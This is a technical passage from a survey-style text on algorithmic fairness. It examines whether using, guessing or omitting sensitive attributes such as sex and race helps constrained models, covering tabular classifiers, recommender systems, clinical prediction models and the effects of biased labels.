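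The unconstrained rule has a gap of 30 points between the true groups. Among the people who look like A it accepts 64 of 100, and among those who look like B it accepts 46 of 100. The measured gap is therefore only 18 points. A developer who retrains for equal acceptance between the guessed groups would close this gap by refusing 18 of the twenty 0.6s who look like A. Both guessed groups would then have an acceptance rate of 46%, but the true groups would not:

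| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70% | 40% | 76.0% |
| Parity between guessed groups | 55.6% | 36.4% | 74.2% |
| Aware rule, given the guess | 55% | 44% | 71.3% |
| Aware rule, given true s | 50% | 50% | 71.0% |
| Best blind rule | 34% | 34% | 67.4% |

Enforcing parity between the guessed groups leaves a gap of about 19 points between the true groups. Applying a rule designed for the true attribute to the guessed one leaves a gap of 11 points. Both plug-in rules are more accurate than the best blind rule, but only because they do not satisfy the constraint. Equal opportunity has the same problem, since equalizing the true positive rates of the guessed groups reduces the gap between the true groups only from 20 points to 14.

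Generali Lince and colleagues prove with two counterexamples that neither approach guarantees demographic parity. In the first, a predictor's outputs have the same distribution in both guessed groups, but 40% of one true group and 60% of the other receive predictions between 0.30 and 0.55. In the second, a predictor exactly satisfies demographic parity with the true s, but when a guess replaces s, it gives predictions above 0.625 to 25% of one group and 50% of the other.

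### True attribute, hard guess or probability

The same researchers compared these options on real data. Their algorithm, FAUST, adjusts the predictions of an existing regression model towards demographic parity. Its aware version uses the true s. Its blind version uses each person's probability of belonging to each group, estimated from their features, to find the smallest adjustment needed. They also tested two plug-in methods. The "hard" plug-in assigns each person to the more likely group and applies that group's aware adjustment. The "soft" plug-in computes the adjusted prediction for both groups and averages them, weighted by the person's group probabilities.

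They predicted first-year law school grades with race as the sensitive attribute, communities' rates of violent crime with the majority's race as the attribute, and the age of people in Adult with gender as the attribute. They used linear regression for the outcome and logistic regression for the group, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The table gives the squared error and the distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions when each method aims at exact parity. Both are relative to the unconstrained model, which scores 1.00 on each:

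| Dataset | True s | FAUST with probability | Hard plug-in | Soft plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 1.03 / 0.11 | 1.05 / 0.11 | 1.03 / 0.37 | 1.02 / 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime | 1.64 / 0.13 | 1.90 / 0.09 | 1.71 / 0.23 | 1.49 / 0.27 |
| Adult (age) | 1.01 / 0.06 | 1.06 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.10 |

Blind FAUST removed about as much disparity as the aware version on all three datasets. On Law School, its error was also almost the same. On Communities and Crime, enforcing parity raised the squared error by 90% without the true attribute and by 64% with it, so a good estimate did not make up for the missing attribute there. The plug-in methods left much larger gaps. On Adult, the hard plug-in left 85% of the original gap, and the soft plug-in slightly widened the gap.

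It may seem odd that the soft plug-in did worse than the hard one, since it uses more information. The earlier salary example shows why this can happen. Men's predictions are $10,000 higher than women's at every rank and the groups are equal in size, so parity with the true attribute moves every prediction by $5,000. Now suppose sex is known only through a proxy that is right for 80% of each group and is unrelated to the predictions:

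- The hard plug-in raises 80% of the women's predictions by $5,000 and lowers the other 20% by $5,000, an average increase of $3,000. Men's predictions fall by $3,000 on average, so $4,000 of the gap remains.
- The soft plug-in changes each prediction by only $3,000, because the two possible adjustments partly cancel. Women's predictions rise by $1,800 on average and men's fall by as much, so $6,400 remains.

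Averaging makes the smallest corrections for people whose group is uncertain, and nothing else makes up for the shortfall. Blind FAUST also uses the group probabilities, but it chooses all the adjustments together so that the groups' final distributions match.

The quality of the probabilities still matters. When Generali Lince and colleagues added random noise to them, the groups looked more alike than they were, so FAUST corrected too little and the gap grew, while the error hardly changed. Noise in the outcome predictions raised the error but left the gap near zero. On Communities and Crime, which has 128 features, 100 training records were too few for a good trade-off, but 500 were nearly as good as the full training set.

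Another experiment varied how strongly the features reveal the group in simulated data. The hard plug-in matched the aware model only when the features almost determined the group, and it left large gaps at moderate strengths. When the features revealed very little, blind FAUST reached parity by giving nearly everyone the same prediction, which greatly increased its error. Requiring exact parity was a poor choice here because the unconstrained model would have been almost fair already.

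### How both results can hold

On the Adult dataset, Oneto and colleagues found that using predicted sex worked well, while Generali Lince and colleagues found that it barely reduced the gap. These results are compatible because the studies used different fairness criteria. Oneto and colleagues tested equal opportunity for a yes-or-no decision, which compares the share of each group's actual positives that score above a single cut-off. Errors in predicted sex can distort scores away from the cut-off without changing that share. Generali Lince and colleagues tested demographic parity for regression, which compares the groups' predictions at every rank, so errors anywhere in the range can leave a gap.

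The training also differed. Oneto and colleagues refitted their group models to the guessed groups, then chose the setting with the lowest disparity among those whose accuracy was above 97% of the best. If they measured that disparity with the true attribute, this choice could have offset some of the errors in the guess. The plug-in methods in the FAUST study inserted the guess into a finished formula, so they could not adjust for those errors. As a baseline, Oneto and colleagues used a single linear formula, whereas Generali Lince and colleagues used a blind method designed to approach the optimum.

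A lender with records of past borrowers' sex can check which case applies by training the plug-in model, applying it to past borrowers held out from training, and measuring the gap between the true groups. If the gap is too large, the lender can switch to a method that uses probabilities.

### Corrections fitted with a noisy attribute

Sometimes a developer knows s reliably for new applicants but has only an error-prone record of it in the training data, perhaps from a third party or crowdsourced labels. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) analyses this case for the equalized odds method of Hardt and colleagues. For yes-or-no predictions, that method keeps or reverses each decision with a probability that depends on the decision and the person's group. The developer chooses these probabilities using the noisy s, then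 applies them using the true s.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that this correction cannot widen the gap in either true positive rates or false positive rates if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true label and the same true group, errors in the recorded attribute are unrelated to the original decision.
- For each label, the two groups' error rates in the recorded attribute add up to at most 100%, and neither is 100%.

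The second condition is easy to meet, because if errors are equally common in both groups, the record only has to be right at least half the time. Random errors in the record make the original classifier look fairer than it is, so the method corrects it too little, as parity between guessed groups did in the worked example. At an error rate of 50%, the groups look identical and the method normally leaves the classifier unchanged. Weaker correction usually also means fewer mistakes in the final decisions. Awasthi and colleagues prove that noise in the record never increases these mistakes when all four combinations of group and label are equally common and every record is equally likely to be wrong. In their other experiments, noise occasionally increased them, usually by a negligible amount.

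The first condition is the harder one to meet. It could hold if a developer guesses gender from height and predicts job performance from academic grades. It is likely to fail if both predictions use the same features, as in the plug-in method of Oneto and colleagues. Suppose a bank accepts creditworthy women and men equally often, but guesses applicants' sex using occupation, which also affects the credit score. Creditworthy applicants guessed to be men may then have a higher acceptance rate than those guessed to be women, and adjusting the model to close this gap would make it accept creditworthy women and men at different rates. Awasthi and colleagues show that even a moderate violation of the condition can leave a classifier less fair than it was before correction. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for missing demographic data, Wang, Yin and colleagues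 (2025) warn that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

If no dataset records both s and the label, the developer cannot measure the true gap at all. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, bound it instead. One dataset contains features and s, from which someone trains a predictor of s and measures its errors. Another contains features and labels, on which the developer uses that predictor. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the bound for true positive rates is

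true gap ≤ measured gap + (U/2)(1/r_A + 1/r_B)

where U is the share of people whose group the predictor gets wrong, and r_A and r_B are the shares of all people who have a positive label and appear to belong to A or B. If U is 4% and both r_A and r_B are 25%, the last term is 0.16. Even with a predictor that is right for 96% of people, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 16 points. That is the worst case, in which every error falls among people with positive labels and in the most harmful way.

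Equal rates across the predicted groups minimize this worst case only if the predictor's errors are balanced. Suppose 3% of all people are men predicted to be women, and 1% are women predicted to be men. If the model accepts 70% of the positives in both predicted groups, the true gap could be as large as 0.19. If it accepts 70% of the positives among predicted men and 67% among predicted women, the largest possible gap falls to 0.16. Bharti and colleagues give a method for adjusting a trained classifier to minimize the worst-case gap with the least loss of accuracy.

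The bound applies only if the predictor is fairly accurate. Among other conditions, the number of people wrongly placed in a group can be at most half the number of people with positive labels who are predicted to belong to it. The random forest that Oneto and colleagues trained on Adult is right for 88% of people but fails this condition, so the bound gives no guarantee for it. People with high incomes whom it classified as women can make up at most about 12% of all records, which limits the men mistaken for women to about 6%, but the actual figure was 8.7%.

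### When the training data also lack the attribute

A developer may have no record of the sensitive attribute s for anyone. Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, rely on prior knowledge of which features are related to s. For gender in the Adult dataset, they choose age, relationship and marital status. They train a neural network to extract a hidden variable from these features and the label, and then penalize a classifier for any correlation between its predictions and that variable.

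Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, infer hidden groups by assuming that some features are distributed differently in each group. They fit a mixture model to estimate these distributions and each person's probability of belonging to each group. They then subtract from every feature the part that these probabilities predict, and train a linear or logistic model on the remainder while limiting or penalizing the model's dependence on the estimated groups. They report substantially smaller disparities on the Adult, COMPAS and Arrhythmia datasets, with a modest loss of accuracy.

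This approach is weak because nothing labels the hidden groups. Zhu and Wang object to clustering methods because the clusters may reflect gender when the developer is concerned about race, and a mixture model has the same problem. Lin and Booth's method for choosing between candidate features may make it worse. In regression, they fit a mixture model to each candidate and keep the one that gives the most accurate final predictions. Removing a grouping unrelated to the outcome doesn't reduce accuracy, so this method can select an irrelevant grouping over the sensitive one. Even a small sample with the true attribute would let a developer check whether the estimated groups match the groups they want to protect.

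## Do the findings carry over to recommender systems?

A recommender system predicts which films, courses or jobs a person will like, usually from past ratings by that person and others. An attribute-aware recommender can ignore gender, so in the ideal case it still does at least as well as a blind one. Using gender may help a recommender less than it helps the bank in earlier sections, because a recommender already learns a separate set of numbers for every user. There is also less experimental evidence, because the main studies of fair recommendation seldom compare results with and without gender as an input while a fairness constraint is active.

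### How a recommender predicts a rating

The standard method, matrix factorization, describes each user i by a short list of numbers, the user vector p_i, and each film j by an item vector q_j of the same length. In the version that Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, used, the predicted rating is

p_i·q_j + u_i + v_j

Here u_i is the user's tendency to rate high or low, and v_j is the film's general appeal. If a user has the vector (0.8, −0.2) and a film has (1.0, 0.5), their dot product is 0.7. Adding u_i = 0.1 and v_j = 3.4 gives a predicted rating of 4.2. Training sets these numbers to minimize the squared error on known ratings, plus a penalty that keeps the vectors small. One number in a user's vector may come to track a taste for musicals, although nobody labels it.

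Gender can enter this formula in several ways:

- A group offset, b_s, adds the same amount to every film's score for all women. It never changes the order of anyone's list, and u_i can already do the same job.
- A gender-by-film term, s_i·c_j, raises a film's score for one gender and lowers it for the other, so it can reorder lists.
- Separate parameters for each group let women and men have different models. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, report that Kamishima and colleagues built such models from 2012 onwards, with a penalty on differences between the groups' predicted ratings.

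When a factorization machine, which accepts extra columns of user data, receives gender as an input, it learns a vector g_s for each gender and adds a gender-by-film term, g_s·q_j, to the score. Because p_i·q_j + g_s·q_j equals (p_i + g_s)·q_j, a model without gender could make the same predictions by adding g_s to each user's own vector, p_i. The bank's model cannot do this, because it applies fixed weights to applicants it has never seen.

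Gender should therefore help most with users who have rated few films. The penalty on vector size keeps such a user's vector near zero, so the predictions are close to those for an average user. With g_s in the formula, they are instead close to those for an average user of the same gender.

### Why user vectors reveal gender

If women and men tend to like different films, a vector that predicts someone's ratings well will usually carry information about their gender. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. Predictions must carry information about gender if the information they give about the outcome exceeds the uncertainty that remains once gender is known.

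The condition is more demanding than the paper suggests. Suppose there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a user will like a film, and knowing the user's gender reduces it to 0.9 bits. The theorem then applies only to a nearly perfect recommender, one that supplies more than 0.9 bits of information.

Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M without supplying gender, then tried to predict gender from the vector it learned for each user. With 50 numbers per vector, they predicted gender correctly for 77.8% of users, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "man". They also predicted which of seven age groups a user belonged to, with 44.9% accuracy against a baseline of 34.7%.

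Resheff and colleagues used adversarial training to remove this information. A second model learns to predict gender from the user vectors, while the recommender adjusts the vectors to make that prediction fail. With 10 numbers per user, the accuracy of gender prediction fell from 77.0% to the 71.7% baseline, and other types of classifier did no better. But accuracy is a coarse test when most users are men. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for women and for men, so always guessing "man" scores only 50%.

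*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) explains that such filters aim to make the user vector independent of gender, so that every score computed from it is also independent of gender. A filter therefore pushes a recommender towards demographic parity, whether or not parity is the right goal.

### Measuring disparity between users

Yao and Huang propose four measures based on rating errors. Each one compares the average error for women with the average error for men on the same item, then averages the gaps over all items. Suppose a course has these ratings:

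| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average true rating | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average predicted rating | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average error | −0.5 | +0.5 |

*Value unfairness* is the gap between the groups' signed errors, which is 1.0 in this example. *Absolute unfairness* ignores the direction of the errors, so it is 0. *Underestimation unfairness* counts only predictions that are too low, and *overestimation unfairness* only those that are too high; both are 0.5. Yao and Huang also measure *non-parity*, the gap between the groups' average predictions. It is also 0, even though the system underrates the course for women and overrates it for men.

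All four error measures average over a group's members before comparing the groups, so individual errors can cancel out. If the system overrates a course by two points for half of the women and underrates it by two points for the other half, the average error for women is zero.

A second disparity is in the quality of the ranked lists. In *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues (2020) measured precision, the share of recommended films that match a user's held-out ratings. For ten-film lists on MovieLens 1M, a method that relies on similar users had a precision of 0.235 for men and 0.162 for women.

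In the four methods Mansoury and colleagues tested, precision for women was between 69% and 74% of precision for men. They consider SVD++ the fairest of the four, but its gap was smaller mainly because its precision was low for everyone. Some of the difference between men and women is probably due to the amount of data. Men had an average of 139 training ratings and women 115, and recommendations also have fewer chances to match when a user has fewer held-out ratings.

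A system can also show the groups different items. In *Stereotype-aware collaborative filtering*, Frisch, Leger and Grandvalet call a recommender ε-fair if, for every pair of films, the share of women for whom it ranks the first above the second differs from the corresponding share of men by at most ε.

### When equal recommendations are the right target

In the MovieLens data that Yao and Huang used, women gave musicals an average rating of 3.79 and men gave them 3.58. A film recommender that ignored this difference would serve some users worse without clearly benefiting anyone, so Yao and Huang prefer to equalize errors. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes a related principle, "fitness", under which goods should go to the people who can benefit most from them. It adds that job search has stricter fairness requirements, which are often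 subject to regulation.

Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, accept gender differences in recommendations of films and Facebook pages but not of careers and college majors. In their Facebook data, only 27% of computer science majors were women. A recommender that reproduced this pattern accurately could discourage women from considering the subject.

Yao and Huang also use course recommendation as their main example, but they assume that students' ratings reflect their true preferences, so the problem for them is that the system fails to predict which women would enjoy science. Islam and colleagues think social bias partly shaped the recorded choices, so they don't consider it enough for recommendations to match those choices. This disagreement resembles the one over biased labels in lending, and better prediction cannot settle it.

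### Penalties that use gender only in training

Yao and Huang added each of their measures to matrix factorization as a penalty. Gender determines the penalty but never appears in the prediction formula. They tested the method on simulated course ratings and on MovieLens 1M:

| Penalty | Simulation: squared error | Value unfairness | Non-parity | MovieLens: squared error | Value unfairness | Non-parity |
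|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.362 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.036 |
| Value unfairness | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.324 | 0.886 | 0.223 | 0.041 |
| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.251 | 0.887 | 0.236 | 0.010 |

In the simulation, most women disliked science courses and most men liked them, and students were more likely to rate some types of course than others. The penalty on value unfairness reduced both disparity and error by more than half. The penalty on non-parity narrowed the gap in average predictions but made value unfairness worse. On MovieLens, none of the penalties changed the error much, and the penalty on value unfairness reduced that unfairness by only about 5%, so the large gains in the simulation did not carry over to these real ratings.

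A user's gender can affect her recommendations even though this formula is attribute-blind. The recommender makes predictions for the same people it trained on, and the penalty pushes women's and men's vectors in different directions. A woman and a man with identical ratings can therefore get different predictions, which could not happen with the bank's blind model.

Penalties of this kind also require data on most users' gender. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) varied the share of users whose attribute the developer knew. With at least 90% known, penalized models were much fairer than ordinary matrix factorization, but their fairness declined quickly once the share fell to 50% or less. Filling in the missing values with predictions worked better than using only the known values on MovieLens 1M, but not on Tenrec, another recommendation dataset, where the predictions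 were less accurate. Inaccurate predictions of the attribute also undermine the constraint when plug-in estimates are used on tabular data.

### Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering

Islam and colleagues wanted to recommend careers and majors, but each user has at most one of these on record. Their method, Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering (NFCF), therefore learns about users from their films or Facebook pages first. It works in three steps:

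1. A neural network learns user vectors by predicting which films a user has rated or which pages they have liked. It does not use gender.
2. The developer averages the women's vectors and the men's vectors, and takes the direction of the difference, v_B. Every user vector p then becomes p − (p·v_B)v_B, which removes its component in that direction.
3. The network learns to recommend careers or majors while the user vectors stay fixed. A penalty discourages it from giving women and men different average probabilities for the same career.

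NFCF uses gender to calculate v_B and the penalty, but never as an input to the network. The second step makes the two groups' average vectors equal, much as Donini and colleagues' constraint equalizes average scores. A neural network can still use other differences between the groups, such as how widely their vectors spread, so the penalty is still useful. Because step 2 applies the same subtraction to everyone and step 3 does not change the vectors, a user's own gender has almost no effect on her recommendations. In this respect, NFCF is closer to the bank's blind model than Yao and Huang's method is.

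The hit rate below is the share of test users whose actual career was in the top five suggestions, or whose major was in the top ten. The disparity ε is the average, over careers or majors, of the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' probabilities, where 0 is parity:

| Version | MovieLens careers: hit rate | ε | Facebook majors: hit rate | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.559 | 0.376 |
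| Debiased vectors only | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0.557 | 0.363 |
| Penalty only | 0.665 | 0.120 | 0.556 | 0.314 |
| Both (NFCF) | 0.670 | 0.083 | 0.551 | 0.302 |

On MovieLens, the two corrections together reduced the typical ratio between the groups' probabilities from about 1.21 to 1.09. The test set had roughly 1,500 users, so the differences in hit rate are well within sampling error. The Facebook results are weaker, since an ε of 0.302 still corresponds to a ratio of about 1.35.

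Islam and colleagues also report that women made up 48% of the Facebook users whose top suggestion was computer science, up from 27% of those who had chosen it. But 62% of the users with a recorded major were women, so if 48% is a raw share, men were still more likely than women to receive this suggestion.

These results show that a blind recommender can become much fairer with little loss of accuracy. No version of the network received gender as an input, so the results do not show whether including it would have helped.

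### Comparisons with and without gender

Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, did vary the input. They trained the same factorization machine with and without gender on two MovieLens datasets and on a sample from LastFM, a music service. The table gives precision for lists of 50 items and the number of different items that the system recommended to anyone:

| Dataset | Users | Precision without gender | Precision with gender | Items without | Items with |
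|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 845 | 0.288 | 0.334 | 970 | 825 |
| MovieLens 1M | 5,755 | 0.214 | 0.203 | 1,988 | 1,703 |
| LastFM | 836 | 0.209 | 0.214 | 4,508 | 3,866 |

Adding gender as an input raised precision on the two small datasets and lowered it on the large one, MovieLens 1M. The range of recommended items shrank on all three. The lower precision on MovieLens 1M does not contradict the containment argument, because that argument covers only the ideal case.

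The precision figures are uncertain because the evaluation may have differed from the published description. A precision of 0.288 means about 14 matches in a list of 50, but the average user of MovieLens 100K had 96 ratings, so the tenth reserved for testing would contain fewer than ten films. The study also had no fairness constraint and did not measure disparity between women and men, so it corresponds only to the unconstrained half of the tabular comparisons.

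Frisch and colleagues come closer to testing a sensitive attribute as a model input. Their model sorts users and films into 15 clusters each and predicts ratings from the clusters. One version also includes a gender-by-film term during training but drops it when making recommendations. The term accounts for differences such as women's higher ratings of *Dirty Dancing*, so the clusters are less likely to separate women from men.

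On MovieLens 1M, a statistical measure of association between cluster and gender fell from 44.4 to 18.0, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The films the system favored for women and for men also differed less, and overall ranking quality did not change significantly. Women still received less relevant lists than men, but the gap was smaller.

This is evidence only for using gender in training, since neither version receives gender when it makes recommendations. Keeping the gender term at that stage would have put the recorded differences in taste back into the rankings. The rankings might then have matched users' ratings better, but the gap that Frisch and colleagues wanted to close would have widened.

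An aware recommender could instead use a gender-by-film term to cancel a gap, as the bank uses group-specific thresholds. Vassøy and Langseth describe such a method by Ashokan and Haas, which takes the difference between the groups' average predictions for an item and adds it to each prediction for one group. If women's average predicted rating for a musical is 3.8 and men's is 3.6, every man's prediction rises by 0.2. The averages then match, and the men are still ranked in the same order by their predicted ratings for that film.

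Including the sensitive attribute in a model does not guarantee fair predictions. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes a comparison between a fairness penalty and a model that includes the sensitive feature but assumes it is independent of the ratings. The penalty produced fairer predictions because the independence assumption was unrealistic. The sensitive feature was whether a film came out before 1990, so the result is only weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on users' gender.

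None of these experiments directly tests whether the large gains from supplying s on tabular data carry over to recommenders. A direct test would train the same recommender under the same fairness penalty, with and without a gender-by-film term at prediction time, and compare the errors at equal disparity. It should report users with few ratings separately, since gender can add the most information for them. Recommenders built on language models need their own test because they may read a user's history and stated gender as text without fitting a vector to each person. In that case, the system might not be able to absorb gender from the ratings alone.

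## When does including the attribute make things worse?

The containment argument is about average error over a whole population. An attribute-aware model can still do worse for a particular group, overfit a group with few records, learn from biased labels, or fail in deployment. Much of the evidence on these failures comes from medical models without a fairness constraint. It shows how s affects accuracy, but is only indirect evidence about whether s helps a constrained model.

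### Lower average error, higher error for some groups

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained two logistic regression models to screen 1,152 people for obstructive sleep apnea. One model received sex and age group as one-hot columns, and the other did not. The table gives their errors on the training data:

| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with them |
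|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| **Everyone** | **1,152** | **20.4%** | **19.4%** |

Adding sex and age to the model lowered the overall error by one point but made predictions less accurate for young men and older women. The model made only about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

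One cause is a formula too simple for the way the attributes combine. In an artificial example from the same paper, only age and sex matter:

| Group | Positive | Negative | Mistakes without attributes | Mistakes with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

A linear model adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female. It can accept young men and old women but refuse old men only if each amount outweighs the negative starting score. It then wrongly accepts young women too, because they get both amounts. It makes 26 fewer mistakes than the model without attributes, but all 24 remaining mistakes are about young women, for whom the model without attributes was always right. A separate column for each combination of age and sex would remove every mistake.

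Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested logistic regression on new patients from six clinical datasets. The attributes were sex and age, except in SAPS, where they were HIV status and age:

| Dataset | Records | Error without attributes | With one-hot columns | With separate models | Worst change for any group, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apnea | 1,152 | 33.2% | 34.2% | 26.2% | +7.8 points |
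| Cardio (eICU) | 1,341 | 28.7% | 29.1% | 29.5% | +8.6 |
| Cardio (MIMIC) | 5,289 | 23.6% | 23.3% | 21.4% | 0.0 |
| Heart | 181 | 18.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | +8.4 |
| Mortality | 25,366 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 20.2% | +0.6 |
| SAPS | 7,797 | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.5% | +23.3 |

One-hot columns raised the overall error on four of the six datasets, although most of the changes were small. Separate models lowered it on five, sometimes by a lot, but on SAPS they raised one group's error by 23 points. The group figures are rough because the Heart test set, for example, has only about 36 people in four groups, so a single patient can shift a group's error by ten points. The paper reports statistically significant harm to at least one group on four datasets with one-hot columns, but its table implies five. For apnea, the table lists six significant gains and four significant harms, although there are only six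 groups.

In data on 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to a model that predicts death lowered its overall test error by 1.4 points, to 27.1%. But the error rose by 2.7 points for black men and by 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was "other". The developer can undo this harm by using the model without sex and race for those two groups, though choosing the right model still requires knowing each patient's sex and race.

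### Separate models and small groups

A linear model with one column per group still gives each feature the same weight in every group. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this can reduce accuracy. If a high value of a feature predicts success in one group and failure in the other, no single linear classifier can be more than 50% accurate in both groups, even with s as an input, whereas a separate classifier for each group can be perfect.

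Their method, *decoupling*, first trains several classifiers for each group, each accepting a different number of people. It then chooses the combination of one classifier per group that minimizes a joint loss. This loss can include a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, so the method also works when the developer wants parity.

The drawback is that each classifier learns only from its own group's records. This may be one reason why the independent models of Oneto and colleagues did badly on Adult. Dwork and colleagues reduce the problem with transfer learning, which uses data from one task to improve performance on a related one. To train the classifier for group k, they minimize

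n_k·L_k + θ·n_o·L_o

Here n_k and L_k are the number of records and the average loss in group k, and n_o and L_o are the same quantities for everyone else. With θ = 0, the model for group k is trained only on that group's records, and with θ = 1 all records count equally. Dwork and colleagues choose θ by testing several values on records held back from training.

They also derive an error bound that indicates when a group has enough data to train a classifier on that group alone. The threshold is (2/Δ²)·ln(2N/δ) records, where N is the number of candidate classifiers and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how different the groups are: the margin by which one classifier beats another changes by at most Δ from one group to another. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, a group needs about 2,100 records. If the groups differ more and Δ is 0.2, it needs about 530.

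Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 47 public datasets using linear regression. It often had lower error than a blind model, and much less often had higher error. Without transfer learning, however, separate models did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a single model with s as an input. The "sensitive attribute" in each dataset was just the first two-valued feature with at least 100 records for each value. The experiment therefore confirms that separate models can overfit, but it doesn't show how often they would if the attribute were sex or race.

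A developer can also check whether each group benefits from its own model. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions. *Rationality* requires that a group's own model be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model that ignores s. *Envy-freeness* requires that it be at least as accurate for the group as any other group's model. The test compares two models on the held-out people whom only one of them classifies correctly. If the pooled model alone classifies 15 women correctly and the women's model alone classifies 5 correctly, the women's model is probably less accurate for women.

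Their procedure splits the data by one attribute at a time and discards any set of models that fails these tests. On five datasets it produced no significant violations, while logistic regressions fitted separately to every group produced between zero and three per dataset. But the procedure can reduce accuracy. On COMPAS arrests, the largest gain for any group was 2.2 points with the procedure and 11.5 points with fully separate models.

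The three violations on COMPAS arrests could be due to chance, since they came from 36 comparisons at a 10% significance level. The procedure also keeps a separate model unless the data show that it does harm. Groups with few held-out records rarely have enough data to show this, so the groups most exposed to overfitting get the least protection. Ustun and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which would require evidence that a separate model helps.

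### When a constraint misfires

Including the sensitive attribute s cannot deliver parity if the constraint doesn't control the model's actual decisions. When Khatti and colleagues used a less steep score-converting curve, their models satisfied the substitute constraint but fell well short of the required p-% ratio, even with s as an input. Multiplying the scores by 50 made the curve much steeper, and the actual ratios then closely matched the required ones.

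Parity can also hold in training and disappear on new people. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained neural networks on artificial data with a constraint on equalized odds. They measured the larger of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates:

| Permitted gap | Gap in training | Gap on new data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.373 | 0.430 | 85.5% |
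| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.332 | 87.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.283 | 84.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.275 | 83.8% |

The strictest constraint almost eliminated the gap on the training data but only reduced it from 0.430 to 0.275 on new data. The smallest subgroup, people in the minority group with a negative label, had about 50 of the 2,500 records, half of them in the training set. The constrained network appears to have memorized those training records instead of learning a general pattern. Sampling noise in such a small test group would account for a gap of only about 0.1.

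Chang and Shokri did not compare models with and without s as an input, so their experiment cannot show whether including it widens this gap. The benchmark comparisons described earlier suggest that it usually does not, since adding s to a constrained model never raised disparity on new data by more than the variation between runs. Adding s as a single column gives a linear model one more weight, which is unlikely to cause much overfitting, whereas training separate models for many small groups adds far more weights.

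A constraint can also misfire by making the better-served group worse off, and s lets a developer do this precisely. Dwork and colleagues consider the joint loss

(1 − λ)(L_A + L_B) + λ|L_A − L_B|

With error rates of 10% for group A and 20% for group B, and λ = 0.75, the joint loss is 0.15. If no model can lower B's error rate, raising A's to 20% reduces the joint loss to 0.10, even though more people get a wrong prediction and nobody benefits. Dwork and colleagues show that this cannot happen when λ is at most one half.

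### Biased labels

If the labels are biased, s can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while making predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B have identical arrest records. The police catch 80% of repeat offenders in A and 50% in B. Members of A needed fewer offences to build up the same record, and fewer of them reoffend:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
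| Reoffend | 40 | 50 |
| Police arrest again | 32 | 25 |
| Predicted risk with s | 32% | 25% |
| Predicted risk without s | 28.5% | 28.5% |

The model that uses s predicts arrests better, but it ranks group A as riskier although B is riskier. The average squared distance between the predicted and true rates is 0.034 with s and 0.030 without it.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that omitting a feature can improve predictions of the true outcome. This happens when, among people who are alike on all the other features, the feature's correlation with the recorded outcome has the opposite sign to its correlation with the true outcome. This form of the result requires the model's prediction to be linear in that feature. Their example omits neighbourhood rather than a sensitive attribute, but the theorem applies to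 both.

Biased labels do not always justify leaving out s. By the same algebra, if the two groups are equal in size, including s improves predictions of the true outcome when the true difference between the groups has the same direction as the recorded one and is more than half as large. In the example, the recorded difference is 7 points, so including s would help if A's true reoffending rate were more than 3.5 points above B's.

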